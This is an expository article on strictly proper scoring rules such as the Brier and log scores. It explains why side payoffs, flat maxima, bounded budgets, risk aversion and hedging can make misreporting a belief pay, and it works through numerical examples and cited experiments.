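# Why strictly proper scoring rules can fail to make honest reporting pay

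## What a strictly proper scoring rule guarantees

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a forecaster based on the probability she stated and what then happened. Meteorologists use scoring rules to evaluate rain forecasts, economists use them to learn what people believe, and the public forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus use them to score users' predictions. Most rules in common use are strictly proper, which means that a forecaster maximizes her expected score only by reporting her true belief. This guarantee depends on premises, and since the 1950s researchers have repeatedly found situations in which a premise fails and a forecaster gains by reporting something she does not believe.

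### One forecaster, one question

Suppose a client hires a forecaster to predict whether it will rain tomorrow. She privately puts the chance at p and reports a number r, which may differ from p. After the day ends, the client pays her one dollar minus the squared difference between r and the outcome, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. This squared difference is the Brier score, a penalty that Brier (1950) proposed in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* for grading forecasts at the U.S. Weather Bureau. Brier's original formula adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ranges from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the penalty used here.

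Rain earns the forecaster 1 − (1 − r)² dollars and a dry day earns her 1 − r². She does not know which is coming, so the best she can do is average the two, weighted by her own belief:

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]

The derivative of her expected payment with respect to r is 2p(1 − r) − 2(1 − p)r, which simplifies to 2(p − r). This is positive when r is below p and negative when r is above it, so her expected payment is highest when she reports r = p. This holds for any value of p, so the client can set up the payment rule without knowing her belief.

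Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration. If a client paid r dollars for rain and 1 − r for a dry day, the expected payment would be pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). Its slope in r is 2p − 1, so anyone who thinks rain is more likely than not would expect to earn the most by reporting certainty. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 expects 58 cents from reporting 0.7 and 70 cents from reporting 1. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005 report; journal version 2007) describes the same problem with the linear score for continuous quantities, which leads forecasters to exaggerate the peaks of their distributions.

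A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. A flat fee is proper but not strictly proper. As Border notes in *Convexity and incentive design*, it gives forecasters no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. The same is true of a rule that pays a dollar whenever the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs. Under that rule, someone who believes an event has a 0.7 probability expects the same payment from reporting 0.51 or 0.99 as from reporting 0.7.

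The other famous strictly proper rule is the log score, which pays the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Her expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its derivative, p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), is again zero only at r = p. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so in practice a client adds a constant to make the score look like a payment. As Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) point out in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the log score with its sign reversed is the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models. For a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7, the two rules compare as follows.

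| Report | Brier payment if it rains | Brier payment if dry | Expected Brier payment | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.75 | −0.693 |
| 0.7 | $0.91 | $0.51 | $0.79 | −0.611 |
| 0.9 | $0.99 | $0.19 | $0.75 | −0.765 |
| 1.0 | $1.00 | $0.00 | $0.70 | minus infinity |

The client can multiply every payment by the same positive number, or add a bonus that depends only on the weather, without changing the forecaster's best report. Other adjustments can change it. For example, meteorologists often quote skill scores, which measure a forecaster's average score against that of a reference forecast, such as the historical frequency of rain. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper, although for the Brier skill score the advantage of misreporting fades as the number of independent forecasts grows.

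### Where the theory came from

Brier proposed his score because forecasters graded by their bosses had learned that it was often easier to work out how a forecast would score than to work out the weather, and some were "playing the system". He wrote that under the new score, a forecaster who gave only probabilities of zero and one without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". It is less clear that he proved this. He observed that a forecaster who must give the same probability of rain every day scores best by giving the actual frequency of rain. But Border finds Brier's general argument hard to follow, and credits the first clear proof of strict propriety to the statistician I. J. Good, who dealt with the log score in 1952.

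John McCarthy's two-page 1956 paper, *Measures of the value of information*, gave the first clear statement of the property in its modern form, according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. McCarthy also described every rule that has the property, but without a proof, which Hendrickson and Buehler supplied in 1971. That same year, Leonard Savage used scoring rules as a foundation for subjective probability. The word "proper" seems to come from Winkler and Murphy in 1968. Gneiting and Raftery later made the theorem rigorous for almost any kind of outcome. Even yes/no questions had needed this rigor. In a letter to Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) admitted that a reader named Gleason had found an error in the case of "just two possible weathers", and that McCarthy himself had lost interest and never understood what was at issue.

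### Tangent lines under a curve

The theorem gives a recipe for making strictly proper rules, and every such rule comes out of it, apart from a few pathological ones with badly placed infinities. Start with a chart whose horizontal axis is a probability running from 0 to 1, and draw any strictly convex curve G over it, meaning a curve that bends upward everywhere, like a bowl. When the forecaster reports r, draw the straight line that touches the curve at r. If the event happens, pay her the height of that line at the right-hand edge of the chart. If it does not, pay her the height at the left-hand edge. A forecaster who believes p then expects the height of the line at p, which is

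S(r,p) = G(r) + G'(r)(p − r)

where S(r,p) is the expected score of report r under belief p and G' is the slope of the curve. (Where the curve has a corner and no single slope, any line that touches it there without crossing will do.)

So choosing a report amounts to choosing a tangent line to the bowl-shaped curve, and the forecaster wants the line that is highest at her own belief, p. Every tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the highest line at p is the one that touches the curve there.

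The converse also holds. Under any scoring rule, a report fixes two payments, one for yes and one for no, and the expected payment is a straight line in p between them. On a chart of the lines for all possible reports, the upper edge is a convex curve, because the maximum of any set of straight lines is convex. Strict propriety means that the line for r touches this edge at p = r and nowhere else.

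For the rain forecaster, the curve is G(p) = 1 − p + p², which equals one dollar at p = 0 and p = 1 and falls to 75 cents at p = 0.5. The tangent line at 0.9 rises from 19 cents at p = 0 to 99 cents at p = 1. At p = 0.7, the line is at 75 cents and the curve is at 79, as in the table. For the log score, the curve is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), the negative of Shannon's entropy. Waghmare and Ziegel treat scores as penalties, which reverses the sign, so they call the corresponding function for any rule its entropy. With more than two outcomes, the lines become planes, but the rest is the same. For a quantity such as tomorrow's temperature, meteorologists favour the continuous ranked probability score, which is the Brier score for the question "will it be at most x degrees?" integrated over all x.

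The height of the curve, G(p), is what an honest forecaster with belief p expects to earn. Because the curve is bowl-shaped, she expects to earn more when she is closer to certainty, so information is worth money to her. A forecaster at 0.5 expects 75 cents. If checking the radar would move her to 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chances, she expects 91 cents after checking, and should be willing to pay up to 16 cents to check. McCarthy mainly wanted to create this incentive to gather information. In his letter to Shubik, he recalled wanting to pay a weatherman so that the weatherman would run the same experiments the client would have run in his place. The solution turned out to be equivalent to selling the weatherman the client's business and adding a fair bet on the weather.

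### What a misreport costs

When the report differs from the belief, the forecaster gives up the gap at p between the curve and the line she chose:

G(p) − G(r) − G'(r)(p − r)

This quantity is called the Bregman divergence of G. For the Brier payment, substituting the curve above reduces it to (p − r)². The forecaster who believes 0.7 and says 0.9 loses 0.2², or four cents, and she would lose the same by saying 0.5. An example in Brier's original paper can be used to check the formula. It rained on three of the ten days in the example. A constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored 0.42 on his scale, and a constant 0.2 would have scored 0.44. The difference of 0.02 equals 2 × 0.1², where the observed frequency replaces the belief and the factor of two comes from his doubled penalty.

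For the log score the same subtraction gives

p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r))

which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one distribution is from another. It does not treat the two directions alike. Believing 0.7 and reporting 0.9 costs 0.154, while believing 0.9 and reporting 0.7 costs 0.116. A false claim of certainty costs infinitely much, against nine cents for the forecaster who says 1 under the Brier payment. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, notes that Savage proved the Brier score to be the only strictly proper rule for yes/no questions whose cost is the same in both directions (leaving aside changes of scale).

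A theorem that Mark Schervish published in 1989, and that Gneiting and Raftery restate, lets us picture the expected loss from misreporting as the result of buying the wrong tickets. Suppose a shop sells tickets at every price from zero to one dollar, and each ticket pays a dollar if it rains. A forecaster who reports a probability r must buy all the tickets priced below r. If she believes the probability of rain is p, she wants only the tickets priced below p. If she overstates her belief, she buys some tickets for more than she thinks they are worth, and if she understates it, she misses some that she expects to profit from. Nearly every proper rule for yes/no questions is equivalent to such a shop, with the number of tickets varying by price, plus a payment that does not depend on the report. The rule is strictly proper when every part of the price range contains tickets.

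Strictly proper scoring rules differ in how many tickets they offer at each price. The Brier score spreads tickets evenly across prices, so doubling the size of a misreport doubles both the number of bad purchases and the average loss on each, which quadruples the total loss. The log score concentrates tickets near prices of 0 and 1, in proportion to 1/(q(1 − q)) at price q, which is why it penalizes unjustified near-certainty so heavily.

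### Honest, accurate, calibrated

Honesty here means only that the report equals the reporter's belief. That is clear enough for a person, but applying it to an AI model also requires assuming that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the model, an assumption Oesterheld and colleagues make openly.

A forecaster can be honest and wrong. If she believes 0.7 and any competent colleague would have said 0.1, 0.7 is still her best report, but she will earn less than the colleague over a run of such days. Average scores thus measure accuracy, and someone who reports the true probabilities will beat everyone else in the long run under any strictly proper rule. But when two forecasters are both somewhat off, there may be no fact about who is better. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that different proper rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data.

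Calibration is also different from honesty. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines it over a very long run of forecasts: it should rain on 30 percent of the days when the forecaster said about 30 percent, and likewise for every other probability she used. Over Brier's ten days, a forecaster who said 0.3 every morning would have been perfectly calibrated, with a score of 0.42. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, so whoever made them could tell wet days from dry ones fairly well and would have been dishonest to report 0.3 each time. A forecaster can also be honest but poorly calibrated. In a longer series of 85 rain forecasts, Brier found that the stated probabilities bore some relation to how often it rained, but that the forecaster ought to adjust his scale. That forecaster may still have reported exactly what he believed.

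### What the calculus left out

The derivation above ignored most of what could go wrong. It assumed that the forecaster cared only about her expected payment, so she did not mind risk and had no boss who preferred optimistic forecasts. Border states this as an assumption, and Bickel expresses it in economists' terms as utility that is linear in the score. The gain from honesty also had to be large enough for her to bother. That is not obvious, because the gain is only (p − r)², which is small when r is close to p. The chance of rain had to stay the same whatever she said or did. McCarthy stated that premise explicitly in 1956. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote his fourth assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the person paying "can influence the predicted event", and add that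 most later work relies on it too. Finally, the client had to pay according to whether it rained, but in practice payment depends on what somebody recorded. If the record comes from a gauge under a tree, the forecaster's best report is her probability that the gauge will record rain.

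## How little a small misreport costs

Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the honest report has the highest expected score, but a small misreport may lower that score very little. Suppose the client multiplies the Brier payment by 100, so that a perfect forecast earns $100. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 but reports 0.75 gives up 100 × 0.05² dollars on average, or 25 cents. If she reports 0.71, she gives up one cent.

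She is unlikely to notice the loss, because her pay varies much more with the weather. Compared with an honest 0.7, a report of 0.75 earns her $2.75 more if it rains and $7.25 less if it stays dry, so exaggerating pays on seven days out of ten. If she kept a record of the differences, she would need more than 1,300 such days before the average loss of 25 cents came to twice its standard error. She won't learn from experience to be honest to within five points, so she has to trust the algebra or have some other reason to be honest.

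### Flat maxima

Decision analysts call this a flat maximum because the curve of expected payment against report is almost level near its peak. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards gave an early general treatment in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research* (1973). They cited Murphy and Winkler's 1970 work for the case of scoring rules, and remarked that people had rediscovered flat maxima "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times".

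They were worried about laboratory psychology, where an experimenter cannot directly check that a subject saw what she says she saw. The experimenter can instead pay more for better answers and assume that the subject, who wants the money, answers accordingly. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards called this "validation by cupidity" and thought it was feeble but had no serious competitor. In one of their examples, a subject says which of two lights is brighter and earns a cent for each right answer. She should name the first light whenever she thinks it is more than 50 percent likely to be brighter. But if every degree of confidence is equally common, she can move that cutoff anywhere between 25 and 75 percent and lose at most about 8 percent of her earnings. Choosing a new cutoff at random on every trial would cost her less than 12 percent.

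The subject in that example never states a probability, and this is part of the argument. Take any menu of actions in which each action is the best one under some set of beliefs. Choosing from the menu reveals which set the chooser's beliefs fall in, so the menu works as a coarse proper scoring rule. The longer and more finely graded the menu, the flatter the peak. (One of their remarks is wrong for the rule they use to illustrate it. They write that a subject suffers less from a bad report the more uncertain she is. That is true of the log score, but the Brier cost is (p − r)² at every level of belief.)

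The arithmetic is solid, but in 1973 there was little evidence that flat maxima change behaviour, as Winterfeldt and Edwards admitted. They could not cite a series of experiments that isolated the effect. In several studies they did cite, subjects facing lopsided payoffs chose cutoffs between the one that earned the most money and the one that produced the fewest mistakes. A flat maximum would explain that, but so would a preference for being right. In practice the two explanations work together, because when money barely depends on the answer, a subject's preference for being right, her wish to save effort or her boredom can determine what she says.

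### Rare events

The expected penalty that a misreport adds under the Brier score depends only on the distance between belief and report, so the score does little to discourage misreporting small probabilities. Suppose an engineer believes that a dam has a 0.001 chance of failing this year, but she reports 0.01. If a failure would do $1 billion of damage, her report raises the estimate of expected damage from $1 million to $10 million. The misreport adds 0.009², or 0.000081, to her expected Brier penalty. On the $100 stake, that is less than a cent, the same as if she reported 0.509 when she believed 0.5.

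The same misreport lowers the expected log score by about 0.0067, 83 times the loss under the Brier score. That ratio overstates the difference a little, because the two rules are in different units. Bickel suggests putting rules on a common scale by matching their payments for a correct forecast made with certainty and for a 50% forecast. The $100 Brier payment gives $100 for the first and $75 for the second. The matching log rule pays 100 + 36.07 ln r dollars, where r is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The costs are then as follows.

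| Belief | Report | Brier cost | Matched log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 25 cents | 23 cents |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.8 cents | 24 cents |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.8 cents | 51 cents |

The log and Brier rules hardly differ for probabilities in the middle of the range. For the dam, the log penalty is 30 times the Brier penalty, and understating the risk tenfold brings twice the penalty of overstating it tenfold.

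The drawback of this protection is that the engineer can end up owing money. If she honestly reports 0.001 and the dam fails, she owes $149 under the matched log rule, and the possible debt grows without limit as the reported probability approaches zero. The Brier payment never falls below zero. A client who can't collect debts from forecasters might treat every report below 0.01 as 0.01. That caps the losses, but it also removes the incentive to distinguish a risk of one in a hundred from one in a thousand, which the log score was chosen to provide.

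### Why any side payoff moves the report

The cost of a small misreport has the same form under any rule with a smooth curve G. Near the point where the tangent line touches the curve, the gap between them is approximately

½ G''(p)(p − r)²

where G'' is the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For the Brier payment G'' is 2 everywhere and the formula is exact. For the log score G'' is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a belief of 0.5 and about 1,000 at a belief of 0.001. (The approximation needs the misreport to be small compared with p. It is no good for the dam, where the report is ten times the belief.)

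Because the cost grows with the square of the misreport, it starts from nothing. Now suppose that the forecaster gains something from a higher number apart from the score, perhaps because her manager likes optimistic forecasts. Let this side payoff be worth g dollars per unit of report, so that moving from 0 to 1 would be worth g in all, and let b be the number of dollars by which the client multiplies the score. She now chooses r to maximize

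b[G(r) + G'(r)(p − r)] + gr

The derivative is bG''(r)(p − r) + g. At r = p the first term vanishes and only g remains. If g is positive, however small it is, she gains by going a little above the truth. She stops where the two terms cancel, at

r = p + g/(bG''(r))

Under the Brier payment, the forecaster's best report is p + g/(2b), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if that value falls outside the range. Under other rules, her best report differs from p by roughly g/(bG''(p)) when the shift is small.

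With the $100 stake and a side payoff of ten cents for every percentage point, g is $10 and the shift is 10/200, or five points. The forecaster who believes the probability is 0.7 reports 0.75, loses 25 cents of expected score and collects 50 cents from the side payoff. She gains 25 cents net, and the client gets a report that is five points too high. The matched log rule does about as badly here, with a shift of 5.2 points, but it does much better with an unlikely event. If she believes the probability is 0.01, the same side payoff moves her report to 0.06 under the Brier rule and only to about 0.014 under the log rule.

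Side payoffs can also jump at a threshold. A division head may gain nothing from a slightly higher forecast of demand for a new product, but a great deal if the forecast crosses the line at which the company funds development. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2012) shows that the convexity of G limits how far such an expert will misreport. If every misreport costs at least a fixed multiple of its squared distance from the honest report, an expert who can gain at most a fixed sum will not go beyond the distance at which this minimum cost equals that sum. With the $100 Brier payment, that distance is the square root of 1/100, or ten percentage points, for a prize of one dollar, and twenty points for a prize of four dollars.

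Boutilier also observed that a misreport harms the client only if it changes a decision. So the client can bend the curve most sharply around the probabilities where decisions change, and leave it flatter elsewhere. But what she can pay limits how much she can bend it. On the chart of tangent lines, the slope G' is the difference between the payment for yes and the payment for no. If payments must lie between zero and B dollars, the slope can go from −B to B at most, so the curvature summed over all probabilities cannot exceed 2B. The Brier score uses all 2B and spreads it evenly. Any rule with the same payment limits that curves more than the Brier score at some probabilities must therefore curve less at others.

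*Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* (Lovén, 2026) shows that the expected score lost through a small misreport also grows with the square of the misreport's size under the pseudospherical rules, a known strictly proper family whose formula contains an adjustable power. In the paper, an overseer uses these rules to score an AI system or a human expert on a report of how much better informed it is than a public baseline. Honesty has the highest expected score for every power above 1 and any number of outcome dimensions, which Lovén describes as a classical consequence of strict propriety.

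Lovén's new result, which he calls the True-KL₀ property, is a bound on an "incentive ratio". The ratio concerns one kind of misreport, in which the reporter overstates or understates the precision of its claimed area of competence by some proportion. It compares a term that destabilizes honest reporting with one that stabilizes it, and a value below 1 means the stabilizing term is larger. Lovén proves with computer assistance that the ratio never exceeds 0.7324 for outcomes with two, three or four dimensions and powers between the number of dimensions and that number plus one. With five dimensions, the ratio stays below 1 up to a power of about 5.57 and exceeds 1 from 5.575 on. With six or seven, it exceeded 1 at every power he sampled.

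Honesty still has the highest expected score in every dimension, so a ratio above 1 does not make lying profitable. An overseer also cannot use a ratio of 0.73 to work out how many dollars a lie costs or how large a side payoff the system would resist. Lovén's model leaves out incentives other than the score, which Lovén notes can break propriety.

### Paying for precision

A forecaster usually has to work to form a belief before she can report it, and the flat maximum also weakens her incentive to do that work. If careful study would correct her estimate by five points, it is worth 25 cents to her on the $100 stake.

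*Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) models this with a coin that has an unknown chance p of landing heads, where every value of p is equally likely at the start. The coin will be flipped once tomorrow, and the forecaster will be paid according to a scoring rule for her stated probability of heads. Today she can flip it as often as she likes, at a cost of c per flip. After n flips and k heads, she believes the probability of heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). She stops when another flip is no longer worth its cost.

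Each flip moves her belief less than the one before. The typical movement from one more flip is about √(p(1 − p))/n, and a bowl-shaped curve turns a movement of that size into an expected gain of half the curvature times its square:

G''(p) p(1 − p)/(2n²)

Here G includes the size of the stake. She stops flipping when the gain equals c, after roughly √(p(1 − p)G''(p)/(2c)) flips. With the $100 Brier payment, a cost of one cent per flip and a nearly fair coin, she stops after about 50 flips, and her estimate is off by 5.6 percentage points on average. Halving that error would take 200 flips, and because the 200th flip is worth only a sixteenth as much as the 50th, the client would have to raise the stake to $1,600.

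That relation holds generally. As flips become cheap, the average error shrinks with the fourth root of their cost, multiplied by a constant that depends on the rule. Neyman and colleagues call the part that differs between rules the incentivization index:

∫ (x(1 − x)/G''(x))^(1/4) dx, taken from 0 to 1

A lower index means a smaller error. To compare rules fairly, the paper scales each one so that a forecaster who never flips the coin expects a score of 0, and one who knows its bias exactly expects 1 on average. The log score then has an index of 0.260 and the Brier score 0.279. The paper also derives a rule with the lowest possible index, 0.253.

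Error falls only slowly as the stake rises, so closing even these small gaps in error takes a proportionally larger increase in the stake. A client using the log score would have to raise the stake by about 13 percent to match the precision of the best rule, and a client using the Brier score would have to raise it by almost half. This ranking assumes that the client minds errors in proportion to their size. For a client who mainly fears very large errors, the Brier score is better than the log score and close to the best possible. The theorem strictly covers only the limit of very cheap flips, though the paper's simulations gave the same general picture at higher costs. The rule with the lowest index shares the log score's drawback of putting no limit on a forecaster's possible losses.

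### The best bounded payment is not strictly proper

*Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) starts from the limit on payments, which must lie between zero and one dollar. In its model, the forecaster either does the work or doesn't, and the client wants to maximize the difference in expected payment between a forecaster who has done the work and one who just reports the prior, the probability that everyone starts with. For a single question, the paper proves that the best curve is a V with its tip at the prior. The client needs to know the prior but not how informative the work would be.

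If the prior is 0.5, this is a rule from the previous section, which pays a dollar whenever the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs. If the prior chance of rain is 0.2, the forecaster in effect chooses between a bet that pays a dollar if it rains and one that pays 25 cents if it doesn't. Someone who still believes 0.2 expects 20 cents from either bet, and anyone whose estimate has changed has a reason to prefer one of them.

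The V works because it puts all of the curve's bend at the forecaster's starting probability. Suppose a radar reading would move her from 0.5 to either 0.45 or 0.55. The reading is worth a quarter of a cent to her under a one-dollar Brier payment and five cents under the V. For the previous section's radar, which would move her to 0.1 or 0.9, the V raises the value from 16 cents to 40. Li and colleagues show that when the best rule produces a gain of c dollars, the Brier score may produce as little as c². The weaker the evidence the forecaster can gather, the worse the Brier score does relative to the best rule. Yet a client who doesn't know the prior cannot do much better, since no single rule guarantees more than 32 times c².

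The V is proper but not strictly proper. It gives the forecaster a strong reason to find out which side of the prior the truth is on, but no reason to tell the client how far. The authors regard this as a technicality, because mixing in a tiny amount of any strictly proper rule makes the whole strictly proper and barely weakens the incentive for effort. The mixture is indeed close to the best available reward for effort, but it does very little to deter misreporting. Suppose the prior is 0.5 and the client puts $99 on the V and $1 on the Brier score. A five-point misreport on the same side of the prior then costs a quarter of a cent. If a forecaster who believes 0.7 also has the side payoff of ten cents per point, she will report 1, giving up nine cents of expected score to gain three dollars.

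The same trade appears when the client asks several questions at once. Li and colleagues met the problem in peer grading, where students predict the marks that the teaching staff will give, and the standard rules had failed to make them put in the effort. In an example with ten yes-or-no criteria, each with even odds, careful reading has a one in ten chance of settling each criterion. If the instructor scores every criterion with its own V and averages the results, a student who reads carefully expects 55 cents on the dollar and one who doesn't read expects 50. The better design lets the student choose, after reading, which criterion will count. A student who doesn't read still expects 50 cents, but one who reads carefully has a 65 percent chance of settling at least one criterion and expects about 83 cents.

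This joined rule is the best possible when the beliefs the work might produce are spread symmetrically around the prior. When they are not, a version of it achieves at least an eighth of the best possible incentive. But only one answer earns money, so the student has no financial reason to be truthful about the other nine criteria.

### Larger stakes

The simplest remedy is to pay more, which helps when the side payoff stays the same size. If the client raises the stake from $100 to $1,000 and the side payoff stays at ten cents per point, the shift falls from five points to half a point. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also recommended larger stakes, and said that little else would help for probability estimates. They noticed that multiplying every payment by the same factor leaves the percentage loss unchanged. A forecaster who says 0.75 instead of 0.7 forgoes 0.3 percent of her expected earnings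 at any stake. They did not think this mattered much, because people spend dollars, not percentages. They cited a 1968 experiment with costs and payoffs of up to $10 for a single response.

The client's budget is a harder limit on the incentive. A forecaster with a belief of 0.7 expects $79 from the $100 Brier payment if she reports honestly, but she could get $75 by saying 0.5 without knowing anything about the weather, so only $4 rewards what she knows. The client could deduct $75 from every payment without changing the incentives, but then a forecaster who is confidently wrong would owe up to $75. Most employees, students and volunteers on a forecasting site won't accept that. If payments can't go below zero, the client can strengthen the incentive only by raising the whole payment, including the part anyone could earn by saying 0.5. The budget must also cover every question. If $100 is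 split across a hundred questions, a forecaster who misreports her belief by five points on all of them has an expected loss of 25 cents in total.

Larger stakes also make earnings vary more. At a belief of 0.7, the standard deviation of the honest forecaster's payment is about $18 on the $100 stake and $293 on the $1,600 stake that halves the coin-flipper's error. This gives a risk-averse forecaster a new reason to shade her report. As a solution for the laboratory, von Winterfeldt and Edwards suggested that experimenters cheat by arranging for most subjects to win too little, then adding very easy trials at the end to bring them up to the intended pay. A client who needs forecasts of real events can't adjust earnings this way.

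The side payoff often grows along with the stake. Clients pay more for forecasts about important matters, and forecasters tend to have the most to gain or lose in those same matters. If a product is ten times as large, the company may offer its division head ten times as much for an accurate demand forecast, but her gain in budget and influence from a high forecast may also be ten times as large. The shift depends only on the ratio g/b, so she still exaggerates by five points.

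The client could instead try to learn what the side payoff is and deduct it, as Boutilier proposes. This restores the incentive to report honestly if she knows the payoff exactly, but an approximate estimate leaves room for misreporting because the penalty grows only with the square of the misreport. If she knows what each decision is worth to the expert only to within one dollar, and pays a $100 Brier score less her estimate, the expert may still misreport by up to ten points. To reduce that to five, she would have to know the side payoff to within 25 cents.

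## Risk aversion and hedging across linked questions

A strictly proper scoring rule makes honest reporting pay the most on average, but many people would accept a lower average for a steadier payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, describe a forecaster who thinks a project has a 0.75 chance of success and receives the Brier payment on a $100 stake. If she reports 0.75, she earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, for an average of $81.25. If she reports 0.5, she earns $75 either way. Honest reporting earns her $6.25 more on average but $31.25 less if the project fails, so a sufficiently risk-averse forecaster prefers the certain $75.

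Economists describe her caution with a utility function u, which shows how much she values each amount of money and flattens as the amount grows. With exponential utility, u(x) = −e^(−ax), the number a measures how cautious she is. When a exceeds about 0.023 per dollar, she prefers the safe $75 from reporting 0.5 to the gamble of reporting honestly. Someone that cautious would also accept $26 in place of a coin flip for $100. She does better still by reporting 0.63, which pays $86 or $60 and is worth as much to her as a sure $78.

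### Why reports move towards the middle

A forecaster who honestly reports that success is likely earns more if the project succeeds than if it fails. An extra dollar means less to her when she already has more, so she will give up a little in the good case to get something back in the bad one. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, derive the report that results. Written in odds, it satisfies

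r/(1 − r) = [p/(1 − p)] × [u′(payment if yes)/u′(payment if no)]

where u′ is the slope of the utility curve, or the value of one more dollar. A risk-neutral forecaster values every dollar alike, so the last ratio is 1 and she reports p. For a risk-averse forecaster who thinks yes is likelier, the ratio is below 1 and she reports lower odds than she believes. If the rule treats yes and no alike, her report always falls between 0.5 and her belief, and it moves closer to 0.5 the more risk-averse she is. She has no reason to shade a belief of exactly 0.5 or a belief that she holds with certainty.

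Suppose the client multiplies the log score by b dollars, and the forecaster has exponential utility with coefficient of absolute risk aversion a. She then reports her true odds raised to the power 1/(1 + ab). When ab is 1, she reports the square root of her true odds. If she believes 0.9, or odds of nine to one, she reports three to one, or 0.75. If she believes 0.99, she reports 0.91.

This complicates the case for larger stakes, which help against side payoffs. If the client raises the Brier stake from $100 to $1,000, the cautious forecaster's best report falls from 0.63 to 0.52. That drop is partly due to the assumption of exponential utility. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that the effect of the stake depends on how her aversion to gambling a given fraction of her money changes as the sums increase. If her aversion grows, a larger stake worsens the shading. If it shrinks, a larger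 stake helps, and if it stays constant, the stake makes no difference.

With three or more outcomes, the client can't even assume that the reports err on the side of caution. Suppose a project is worth nothing if it fails, $99 million if it mostly works and $100 million if it works fully. The forecaster gives failure a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly. Under the log score with ab = 1, she reports about 0.41, 0.29 and 0.29, and a client who trusts these numbers values the project at $58 million. Then the forecaster learns that if the project works at all, it will work fully. She now sees two equally likely outcomes and reports them honestly, so the good news lowers the client's estimate to $50 million. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that such reversals can occur under a broad class of scoring rules, including the Brier and log scores, whatever the shape of the forecaster's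 risk aversion.

### Several questions at once

Clients usually ask more than one question and pay the sum of the scores. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, even when the events are strongly correlated, and the average score on each question depends only on the belief and the report for that question. A risk-neutral forecaster therefore reports honestly on all of them. (This is true when she wants the highest expected total, but not when she is competing for a prize.)

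A risk-averse forecaster also cares how much her total payment varies. Suppose the client asks the cautious forecaster about two projects, each with a 0.75 chance of success and its own $100 stake. If the projects are independent, exponential utility lets her treat them separately, and she reports 0.63 for both. If they are sure to succeed or fail together, they amount to one question with a $200 stake, and she reports 0.58 for both, although she still believes each has a 0.75 chance of success.

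She may also own something whose value depends on the event. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance of rain tomorrow, and she has a bet that pays $60 if an outdoor concert goes ahead. She puts the chance of the concert at 90 percent on a dry day and 20 percent on a wet one. The client asks only about rain. If she honestly reports 0.5, the client pays her $75 whether or not it rains, but she probably won't get the $60 if it does. If she reports 0.61, which is her best report when a = 0.023, the client pays her $85 on a wet day and $63 on a dry one. The higher report insures her against losing the bet, at a cost of 100 × 0.11² dollars, or $1.21, in expected score.

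Shading alone would have left her report at 0.5, so the bet accounts for all 11 points of her move away from the middle. Such hedging still requires risk aversion. The bet pays the same whatever she tells the client, so a risk-neutral forecaster would ignore it and report 0.5.

### Do people hedge?

Experimental economists often pay subjects both for playing a game and for predicting how others will play it, which can give subjects a reason to hedge. Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), in *Belief elicitation in experiments*, tested whether subjects do so. In their first game, run in London, the first player could stop at once, leaving both players with 10 points, or trust the second player. The second player could then cooperate, which gave both players 14 points, or take 17 and leave the first player with 7. Every subject chose a move for each role and guessed how many of the nine others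 in the session had cooperated as second player. The guess earned up to 15 points under a quadratic rule. Subjects who trusted could hedge by guessing too low, because the guess would then earn more if few of the others had cooperated.

The researchers paid 30 subjects for both the game and the guess. They paid another 30 for only one of the two, chosen at random at the end, and doubled the value of a point to keep average pay the same. This second group could not hedge, because they would never receive both payments. The two groups behaved almost identically. Sixteen of the subjects who could hedge trusted, as did 17 of those who couldn't, and the average guesses of those who trusted were 6.13 and 6.18 respectively. Nobody mentioned hedging in the questionnaire afterwards, although 8 of the 30 subjects who could hedge said they had made their guess less extreme to reduce risk, which is shading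 within one question rather than hedging across two.

This game gave subjects little reason to hedge. With typical levels of risk aversion, hedging would have been worthwhile only for a narrow range of beliefs. Blanco and colleagues therefore ran a second game in Copenhagen that made hedging both obvious and valuable. Two players each chose X or Y and earned 14 or 16 points if their choices differed, but nothing if they matched. Each player also guessed the other's choice and said how sure she was, for up to 15 points. A player who chose X and guessed with full confidence that the other would choose X was certain to earn at least 15 points. (The payment for the guess was linear in confidence, so it rewarded exaggeration. The researchers wanted to detect hedging here, not to measure beliefs.)

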